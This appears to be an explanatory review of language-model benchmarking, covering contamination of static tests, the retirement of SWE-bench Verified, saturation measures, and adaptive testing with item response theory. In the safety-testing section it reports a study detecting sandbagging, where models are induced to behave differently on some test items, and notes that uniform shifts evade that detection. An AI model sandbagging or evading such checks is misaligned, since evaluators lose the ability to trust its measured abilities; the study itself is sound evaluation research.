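# Dynamic and adaptive benchmarks for language models, and the contamination risk from static data

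## Why fixed tests of language models stop working

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue and answer text, and a benchmark for one usually consists of a few hundred or a few thousand items. An item is one question or task, together with the rule for marking it. The score is normally the percentage of items the model gets right. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, has an item about a company that extends its customers' credit from 30 to 60 days because all its competitors have done so. The right option is that the average collection period goes up. Every model gets that same item, with the same four options and answer key. A test whose items are fixed in this way is called a static benchmark.

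Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces part of a 25-year slump in AI funding to poor results on a speech benchmark that DARPA, the US military research agency, set up in 1987. It traces the revival to a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012. Today developers put benchmark scores in their launch announcements and companies use them to choose products, so it matters whether a score still measures what it did when the benchmark was new.

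Fixed tests of language models often stop working for one of two reasons, contamination or saturation. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score above what the model would get on questions it had never seen. Saturation means that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. A benchmark can be saturated without being contaminated, and it is then still useless for choosing between two systems that both score 97%. A contaminated benchmark may give models clearly different scores but rank them in the wrong order.

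### Copies, near copies and leaked facts

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the collection. They found that 27.7% of the MMLU items they sampled were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web text for training models. The credit-period question was on an ordinary website in a crawl from early 2025, with its four options in the same order and the answer printed underneath.

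That was typical of DCLM-baseline, where 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format and 10.9% appeared as a question alone. Items are on the web because their writers took them from there, because quizzes and other benchmarks reuse them, or because papers and blogs quote them. New benchmarks start clean and become contaminated as copies of their items spread. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no dirty items in the two older collections, but 0.89% of its items were dirty in the January 2025 crawl.

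These rates describe a web crawl, and whether a particular model trained on a given page depends on filtering that most developers don't disclose. The highest rate, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, counts matches to the test's passages. These come from Wikipedia, so finding one on the web doesn't show that the question about it leaked.

Near copies are harder to find. Some differ from the test item only on the surface. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, gives the example of a coding prompt that reappears with one sentence added in front. Other near copies share no wording with the test item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.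 For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the model Olmo 3 contained another function that does the same job, with different names and a different method.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the much larger earlier stage. They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. When they tested the filters that developers use to clean training data, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

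Training on material that resembles a test item can be ordinary education, since any decent programming course covers flattening a list. The survey by Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledges a dispute over whether even lightly reworded items should count as contamination. The best argument for counting them comes from experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues. When they trained models on synthetic semantic duplicates at about the rate they estimated for real data, scores on a reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points on items whose own duplicates the models had not seen. Across their experiments, such gains mostly failed to carry over to related benchmarks, as they would have if the models had learned the subject.

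A model can also benefit from text that contains no version of a test item, only a fact needed to solve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a coding task for Django, a Python framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter anyway in its written reasoning and said it was introduced around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which is information from Django's public release notes. A filter that looks for copies of test items wouldn't remove those notes, and developers want coding models to have read them.

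### The end of SWE-bench Verified

That Django task comes from SWE-bench, the most closely examined case of a benchmark becoming unreliable. Released in 2023, SWE-bench takes its items from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works and whether it broke anything else. Many of the original items were faulty, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per item. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding score in launch announcements.

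On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to stop too. It gave two separate reasons: models had seen the answers, and many of the tests were wrong.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether other models had memorized the answers. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the hidden tests and the "gold patch", the fix that the project's human developers had made. It then had 15 turns to get task details from a target model, and could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the target's reply as it went. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the target revealed each turn. Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

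The targets were OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced material they should not have had:

- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It returned the exact line of the fix, which also checks for a missing password. The hint said nothing about passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in an Astropy task and quoted a code comment word for word.
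- Gemini 3 Flash, with only a task identifier to go on, produced details of the task description and the full patch, down to the line numbers.

These examples aren't equally strong evidence. Opus quoted old code that the fix deleted, so exposure to Astropy's source from before the fix could have been enough to produce those lines. Gemini's answer is much harder to explain without exposure to the fix itself. The examples show that each model had been exposed to some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish a rate.

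In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each task description piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code. The experts noted when the model produced details that nobody had given it. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model could recall parts of the patch or the tests. To measure how much familiarity raised scores, the researchers disguised the projects by rewording the task, renaming and reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes left scores steady on tasks newer than the models, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

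Separately, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required an implementation detail that the description never mentioned. One task's tests, for example, imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the description omitted, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

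The 59.4% is a share of the hard cases, not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still enough to matter when comparing the highest-scoring models. If a model could pass none of those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score it could reach without such knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, though it had risen only six points in six months.

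The two faults also make each other worse. A model that works only from the task description has almost no chance of passing a test that requires a function name the description doesn't give, but a model that has seen the fix can pass it easily. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Near the maximum score, then, the benchmark was measuring exposure to the fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The company's interrogation method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had produced a complete gold patch. OpenAI later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with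 a human check had found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers had found 249. OpenAI named no successor and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose, in place of tasks scraped from project histories.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that the recommendation had lasted five months and that OpenAI published neither audit's task-by-task labels, so outsiders can't recompute old scores using only the sound items. The scores did not disappear at once. OpenAI included a Pro score in its GPT-5.5 launch in April 2026, with an asterisk about memorization, and Anthropic reported in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 notes that its screens had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

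### When the best models tie

A fixed test can saturate even if it is well made and its items never leak. Models improve while the items stay the same, and eventually the leading models answer nearly every item correctly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes that leading models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU. Much harder tests have also saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

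Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. They use "stagnation" for a tie well below any plausible ceiling, since a new kind of model might still break it.

Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ − s₅, divided by the gap's standard error. The standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce in a test of that size. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

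By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. This count depends more on one choice in the formula than the ranking of the benchmarks does. The standard error should shrink as a test gets longer, but a few very large benchmarks would then have dominated the results, so they replaced the number of items with its square root. For example, if the best model scores 80% on a 500-item test and the fifth scores 77%, their formula gives an index of 0.94, which is very high. Using the full 500 gives 0.26, which they class as low. When they made the same change on their own data, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. "Nearly half" is therefore a reasonable summary under one defensible version of the formula, but may not hold under another.

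Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, so hiding the test data didn't seem to make benchmarks last longer. The sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy is useless, but the result does undercut the idea that secrecy is enough. Even when models can't learn a hidden test's answers, they can still get better at the task.

Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the effect of size is partly due to its use in calculating the saturation index.

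Saturation can also be good news. If every leading model passes a valid test, the task may be solved, and it makes sense to retire the test. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch together because the test has too few items, or items that are too easy, to show real differences between models.

### Three remedies, and what stays fixed

People often use "dynamic" and "adaptive" interchangeably, but the words cover three different fixes for these problems.

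An adaptive test chooses the next item based on the model's answers so far. It draws on an item bank, a set of items of known difficulty, and usually relies on item response theory, a statistical account of how the chance of a right answer depends on ability and difficulty. The test skips easy items for a strong model and gives it ones it might get wrong, which measures its ability more precisely with fewer questions. This helps against saturation as long as the bank has hard enough items. It doesn't prevent contamination, because the model may have seen leaked items in training regardless of how the test selects them.

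Live benchmarks deal with contamination more directly by using problems from recent contests, papers or news that didn't exist when the model was trained. This protection weakens as newer models train on later text, which may include those problems, so organizers have to keep collecting new ones.

Transforming old questions takes less work than writing new ones. A program or another language model changes their numbers, names or wording, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did with whole code projects. Memorizing the original text then helps a model less.

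A dynamic benchmark is one that uses either of the last two methods, so that its items are replaced, transformed or generated over time. Chen, Chen and colleagues formally define a static benchmark as D = (X, Y, S), where X is the set of prompts, Y the expected answers and S the scoring function. They define a dynamic benchmark as a pair (D, T), where T is a transformation, and the test that a model takes at time t is Dₜ = Tₜ(D). They sort existing dynamic benchmarks into four families, according to whether new items come from recently published material, fixed rules, a language model or a mixture of these. An adaptive test that only picks items from D, unchanged, isn't dynamic in this sense, though a test can be both adaptive and dynamic.

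The definition allows D to be empty, in which case the items are made from scratch. Otherwise D is an ordinary stored dataset, which Chen, Chen and colleagues call the "static benchmark dataset". It has a publication date and may already be in training data, and whatever T leaves unchanged carries over to the new test. If T swaps the numbers in a school mathematics problem, a model that trained on the original has still been trained on the operations that solve it. Mistakes in D carry over too. The disguised code projects of Chen, Yang and colleagues look new to a model, but its patches must still pass SWE-bench Verified's original tests, including the ones that OpenAI's engineers found to be wrong.

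## Choosing each question to suit the model

Adaptive tests are much older than language models. Nursing and medical licensing exams use them, so two candidates can get different questions and still receive scores that can be compared.

Choosing questions to suit each language model requires a measure of each question's difficulty and a way to compare models that answered different questions, both of which item response theory provides.

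### One scale for models and questions

The theory gives each model a single number, its ability θ, and each item two. Difficulty, b, lies on the same scale as ability. Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. In the two-parameter model, the chance of a right answer is

P = logistic(a(θ − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the item's discrimination, a, is 1.5, a model one unit above that difficulty has an 82% chance and a model one unit below has an 18% chance. If a is 0.5, the same two models have 62% and 38% chances, so the item distinguishes poorly between them.

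On a multiple-choice test even a hopeless model gets some answers right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) · logistic(a(θ − b))

With four options, the floor c is often near 0.25, and b is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between c and 100%. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* but warn against taking "guessing" literally. A language model's floor can also come from a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, or memorization.

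Before testing a new model, the organizers have to calibrate the item bank. They run many existing models on every item and record the results in a grid, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 for each correct answer or a 0 for each wrong one. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make this grid most probable. Items that few models solve get a high difficulty, and items that strong models solve but weak ones fail get a high discrimination. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so organizers usually set the calibration models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of those models.

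Calibration also exposes bad items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items. They dropped 8% of the items because every generative model gave the same answer, so those items couldn't show differences between models. To find wrong answer keys, they flagged items on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker models did. An AI judge considered 81% of the flagged items mislabeled or too ambiguous for a single key, compared with 3% of the rest. Item response theory can give such items almost no weight, while a percentage score counts them like any others. This would have been useful for the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

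### The testing loop

Once the bank has its numbers, the test of a new model goes like this:

1. Set the ability estimate to 0 and choose an item of about that difficulty.
2. Give the model the item and mark its answer right or wrong.
3. Recompute the ability estimate from all the answers so far.
4. Calculate how much each unused item would narrow the new estimate, and choose the best one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

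Adaptive tests differ in how they start and when they stop. *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) describes a test that starts with an item of average difficulty and stops after a set number of items. Others start with a random item, or stop at a chosen level of precision.

The estimate moves in big steps at first. Suppose every item has a = 1.5 and the program begins by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve around 0. The model gets an item of difficulty 0 right, and the estimate, which is its most probable ability, rises to 0.49. It then gets an item of difficulty 0.49 right, and the estimate rises to 0.87. When it fails an item of difficulty 0.87, the estimate falls to 0.57. Without the starting assumption, the estimate would be infinite after a single right answer.

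Step 4 uses Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer should narrow the estimate. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

This is largest when P is 50%, where it equals a²/4. The standard error of the ability estimate, roughly its typical miss, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items answered. A standard error of 0.3 therefore needs a total of 1/0.3², or about 11.1. With a = 1.5, the number of items needed to get there depends heavily on how well their difficulty fits the model:

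| Gap between ability and difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 20 |
| 1 | 82% or 18% | 0.34 | 34 |
| 2 | 95% or 5% | 0.10 | 110 |

A fixed test aimed at average models might put a very strong model in the bottom row, while an adaptive test tries to keep every model in the top row. The choice of items matters more when the items are sharper. With a = 3, five matched items would be enough, but it would take about 500 items that were two units off.

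Correct answers are weaker evidence of ability when a model can guess, so with a guessing rate of c = 0.25, the number of matched items needed for the same precision rises from 20 to 33. Adding up the information from each item also assumes that, for a model of given ability, success on one item is independent of success on another. Two near copies of the same question break that assumption, and the formula then overstates the precision. Li and colleagues checked for this and found unusually strong dependence in about 1% of item pairs on two of their benchmarks.

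### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the approach on models still in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Adaptive testing fits this stage well because a model begins it barely better than chance and ends it able to answer hard questions, so no fixed set of items is suitable throughout.

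The researchers calibrated six benchmarks using published answers from 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They left out fine-tuned and merged models because a cluster of near-identical models can distort the fit. They also left out relatives of the models they planned to test. They then tested six models with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters, each at 61 to 94 points in its training.

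The study compared three methods. The simplest scored each model by its percentage correct on random items. The second also used random items but converted the answers into an ability estimate. The third, Fluid Benchmarking, also used an ability estimate but chose the items adaptively.

Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that is meant to test the same thing, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU for knowledge and reasoning. A smaller distance suggests that the score reflects ability beyond one set of questions. Training-curve variation is the sum of every rise and fall in a model's score during training, divided by the net change. A curve that climbs without dipping has a variation of about 1.

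| Measure (lower is better) | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Training-curve variation | Random items, percentage correct | 29.0 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| | Random items, ability estimate | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
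| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen items did nearly as well as 500 random ones. At 500 items, adaptive selection had almost no advantage in rank distance, as one would expect, since a large random sample also contains plenty of informative items.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute most of the gain in validity to the ability scale and most of the gain in stability to adaptive selection. The table mostly supports this. At 50 items, switching to the ability scale reduces rank distance by 4.1, and adaptive selection reduces it by another 2.3. The scale reduces variation by 3.4 and selection reduces it by 9.2. At 10 items, however, the scale accounts for more of the reduction in both measures.

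Variation also differed widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. At 100 items, random selection with percentage scores had a variation of 49.7 on MMLU but only 3.8 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Dividing by the net change probably explains much of this difference, because ordinary noise produces a huge value when a model barely improves on a benchmark. Still, Fluid Benchmarking had the lowest variation on all six benchmarks, including 2.0 on HellaSwag.

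Adaptive selection also avoided most faulty questions. Using an existing list of labeling errors in MMLU, the researchers counted the mislabeled items in a 100-item test. Random selection included 0.75 on average, and Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01. The program had no data on which answer keys were wrong, but it picks the most informative items, and information grows with the square of discrimination. Mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination, so the program almost never selects them.

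The ability scale can also show progress after the percentage score has leveled off. In the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, its percentage score on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its adaptive ability estimate kept rising.

### Is item response theory a "false promise"?

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues examined tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory to pick a fixed set of about 100 items and estimate the full score from them. The estimates of the average were good, but they varied much more than full-benchmark scores between training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. A developer comparing two training recipes could easily mistake that noise for an improvement. Madaan and colleagues advised against using such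 methods to compare models.

Hofmann and colleagues reproduced part of the problem. At 100 items, tinyBenchmarks gave a training-curve variation of 30.5, against 19.8 for plain random selection and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. They attribute this to the earlier methods using item response theory to build a short test but then giving every model the same one. Their results support this explanation. Scoring randomly chosen items on the ability scale made the curves noisier on three of the six benchmarks, while adaptive selection made them smoother on all six.

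The reply doesn't settle the original complaint, because Madaan and colleagues measured differences between training runs with different seeds, while Hofmann and colleagues measured ups and downs within single runs. The same noisy items could well cause both, but someone would have to repeat the seed experiment with an adaptive test to find out. Until then, a developer choosing between two recipes should run several seeds with either kind of test.

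### ATLAS and finished models

Fluid Benchmarking used about a hundred models for calibration and tested unfinished ones. ATLAS, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used more than 3,000 finished models from the same leaderboard. On each of five benchmarks, it calibrated the items on 90% of the models and tested the method on the other 10%.

ATLAS follows the loop above with two changes. At each step, it finds the five most informative items and picks one at random, which avoids giving every model the same few items and limits their exposure. It stops when the standard error reaches a set target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The researchers tried targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

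On HellaSwag, reaching the strictest target, a standard error of 0.1, took an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. The resulting ability estimates differed from the whole-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. Reaching that target with so few items requires about 2.4 units of information per item on average, more than four times what the best-matched item gives in the worked example. The bank evidently has some very sharp items, or at least some that calibration rated as very sharp.

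An average miss of 0.157 is still too large for a standard error of 0.1, which should produce an average miss of about 0.08. The miss is larger partly because ATLAS used one formula to estimate ability in the short test and another for the whole bank. When the researchers used the same formula for both, the miss fell to 0.087 on HellaSwag but was still about 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. Some models may also have hit the 500-item limit before reaching the target. A target standard error of 0.1 doesn't guarantee accuracy to 0.1, so anyone who sets up such a test should check its estimates against the full bank for at least a few models.

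The savings also depend on having a large bank of questions. When Li and colleagues treated each MMLU subject as its own test, college chemistry had 77 usable items, and meeting the strictest target took all of them. Meeting the loosest took only 18, but the error was about four times as large.

ATLAS ranks models somewhat differently than percentage scores do. Between 23% of models (on GSM8K) and 31% (on HellaSwag) moved by more than 10 places. Ten places is only about a third of 1% of a list of more than 3,000 models, and the two kinds of score correlated at 0.99 and 0.96. The change can matter more among closely matched models. Two models each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on hard items and the second on easy ones.

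When two language models answer the same items, the two-parameter model assigns higher ability to the one whose correct answers have the larger total discrimination, regardless of their difficulty. Difficulty matters for choosing which items to give. In the WinoGrande example, the harder items also discriminated better.

The best evidence that the new rankings are better comes from splitting each benchmark in half at random and ranking the models on each half. On all five benchmarks, the two halves agreed more closely when models were ranked by ability than by percentage, though some gains were tiny. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, where the correlation rose from 0.943 to 0.981. Ability rankings also agreed more closely across related tests. For college and high-school chemistry, the correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.904.

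Li and colleagues also tested whether the calibration holds for models unlike those that produced it, using ARC, a science exam. They removed all 321 models in the Mixtral family, recalibrated the items on the rest and then tested the Mixtral models. At the strictest target, the average error in ability rose only from 0.084 to 0.091. The error was larger for newer models. With items calibrated on models from before May 2024, it was 0.126 on 322 later ones, 50% higher than in the ordinary test but still usable for a rough ranking. However, the later models came from the same leaderboard of open models, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a 2024 calibration would work for the best systems of late 2026.

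### Safety tests

Safety benchmarks seem well suited to adaptive testing because they are large and most current models pass most of their items. A typical item is a harmful request, which a model passes by refusing. "Ability" here means a model's tendency to give the response the benchmark counts as safe.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the Fluid Benchmarking method to six safety benchmarks. They tested how few items the method needed to produce a ranking of ten held-out models that correlated above 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. Where the method could reach that threshold, it used at least 80% fewer items than the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024 it used 99.9% fewer, or roughly six of 5,694 items.

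A correlation of 0.90 among ten models is a fairly loose standard. A test that swapped the first model with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on would still have a correlation of 0.94. Six items may be enough to sort models into safer and less safe groups, but they are a poor basis for judging which of two good models is safer.

The ability scale also spread out models that had tied near the top. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The wider spread makes small differences easier to see, but it adds no evidence that they are real. A model that scored 99.9% on that benchmark failed one item in 1,000, so its exact place at the top of the scale depends on very few answers.

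In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight benchmarks and 192 models. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen adaptively for each model recovered the full score well, reducing the number of items by 97% to 99%.

The researchers could also use their calibrated items to detect some models that were sandbagging, or deliberately behaving differently because they were being tested. They instructed models to be extra cautious on only some of the items. This produces odd patterns, such as a model passing hard items and failing easy ones. Using a statistic that measures how improbable a pattern is, they caught at least 80% of these cases, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The method works less well when a model shifts its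 behavior on every item, since the pattern then looks normal for a model of a different ability. Detecting that shift requires an earlier estimate of the model's ability for comparison.

### A medical exam

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used an unusually good item bank of 2,815 private questions from a Chinese national exam for medical students, with difficulties calibrated on the answers of more than 40,000 students. They gave 38 models both the whole bank and an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of the ability estimate reached about 0.3. The adaptive test took 37 items on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Testing time fell from nearly seven hours per model to about eight minutes.

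Most of that saving came from the full question bank being much longer than the target precision required, not from adapting the questions. In the researchers' simulations, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 adaptive items or 89 random ones. Even the random test was 97% shorter than the full bank, and adaptive selection cut the remaining items by about a third. Other headline savings probably break down similarly, so comparing an adaptive test with random selection is more informative than comparing it with the full benchmark.

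The strongest models needed the most items, with OpenAI's o1 taking 73 and GPT-3.5 Turbo taking 23. As in the worked example, the questions were poorly matched to the model's ability. Most of the exam's questions sit near the level of an average student, and even the hardest has a difficulty of 1.44, below o1's ability of 2.25 on the full bank. No question gave o1 an even chance of failing, so the test had to use many less informative ones.

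Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test exactly reproduced the full ranking of all 38 models. This is surprising because five models in the middle of the table had full-bank abilities between 0.97 and 0.99, and a test with a standard error of 0.3 should have misordered some of them. The ranking result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

To check that the scores reflected more than skill at multiple choice, the researchers gave 34 of the models 141 open-ended medical questions. Scores on these questions had a correlation of about 0.83 with the ability estimates from the adaptive test. The researchers don't recommend using the test to clear a model for clinical use, partly because models can solve complex cases and still miss basic facts that matter for patient safety. An adaptive test is especially likely to miss these gaps because it stops asking basic questions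 once a model has done well on harder ones. They suggest adding a set of safety questions that every model must pass, whatever its estimated ability.

### Stopping early without a calibrated bank

All of these methods need a bank of items that earlier test-takers have answered. The medical exam had answers from students, but most AI benchmarks have to rely on answers from earlier models. A new benchmark has none, and the answers for existing benchmarks often aren't available. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, had to use average scores because so many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items.

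*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a cheaper alternative from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The software, called optstop, asks questions in random order and tracks how uncertain the score is, without estimating each question's difficulty or choosing the most informative one. Because a model's answers vary, evaluators often ask it each question several times. Optstop stops repeating a question once its result is clear, and stops the whole test once the overall score is precise enough. In the main experiments, the score was precise enough when its 97% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true score, was less than five percentage points wide.

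Pilditch tested Optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. Optstop would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%, and it changed the final score by 0.6 percentage points on average. Graded scores, such as marks for a piece of writing, needed fewer attempts than right-or-wrong answers because each one carries more information. The savings are large partly because the starting plan had so many attempts per item. Running every item once would have cut attempts by 90%, so an evaluator who already does that has much less to gain.

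The method requires the items in each group to be statistically interchangeable and in random order. If the easy questions come first, the test may stop before it reaches the hard ones. An adaptive test doesn't pick its items at random, so an evaluator can't simply add optstop to it.

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, a test that stops early could easily miss that success. So when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop treats its uncertainty as five times larger and keeps testing. The lowest score in the nine main settings was about 5%, so none of them triggered this rule, but Pilditch tested it separately.

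A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch says that optstop controls the interval's width but doesn't guarantee that it contains the true value. Planning more attempts than the stopping rule requires would be sensible for a decision that depends on a threshold, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release.

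### One number for several skills

Basic item response theory assumes that one ability explains a model's performance on the whole test. When the test mixes different skills, the ability estimate can be precise but misleading.

Hofmann and colleagues tried using a single scale for all six of their benchmarks, but it hid a decline in one model. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. On the combined scale, its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. The researchers went back to a separate scale for each benchmark. Estimating several abilities per benchmark instead of one didn't consistently improve the fit.

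The problem is worse for safety, because its parts can conflict. Across the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, a single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77%. The first was strictness in refusing, the second was truthfulness, and the third involved harm that depends on context. Truthfulness had almost no relation to strictness. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that checks whether they answer harmless ones. A single "safety ability" score might therefore reward a model for refusing everything, or average its failures to refuse harmful requests with its failures to answer harmless ones, which would hide how common each is.

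An adaptive test that selects questions only for precision could also draw too many from whichever topic has the questions that best distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Li and colleagues recommend rules that keep the topics balanced, such as requiring a minimum number of questions from each. These rules make the test somewhat less efficient, but they are worthwhile whenever people will read the score as a summary of a whole subject.

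### When the calibration runs out

Human exams are typically calibrated on thousands of test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks have thousands of items but perhaps only one or two hundred models to calibrate them on. With so few models, some items will seem by luck to separate strong models from weak ones almost perfectly, and an adaptive test tends to select those items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this overestimate by splitting their models in half and calibrating the items on each half separately. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the second. Adding mild assumptions about what values are plausible raised this to 68%. Even with that improvement, a test built on the best-looking items will appear more precise than it is.

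*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also gives small groups of models and large item banks as a reason to check the fit. One check is to invent items with known properties, simulate answers from as many models as the real calibration will use, and see whether the program recovers those properties. If it can't, there is little reason to trust it with real answers.

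More calibration models won't help if all of them are weaker than the one under test. Suppose every calibration model fails the same 40 items in a bank. Some of those items may be slightly too hard for the models and others far beyond them, but the grid contains the same column of zeros for each, so calibration effectively gives them all the same maximum difficulty. The test will quickly move a better model to those 40 items. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, it then can't distinguish the hard items from the nearly impossible ones, and its estimate of the model's ability becomes coarse where people most want detail.

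ATLAS and the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both removed items from their banks when models' results on them varied too little, since an item that every model fails can't help tell those models apart. That is sensible for measuring existing models, but it discards questions that might have distinguished between the next generation. It would be better to set them aside and try them again on each new model.

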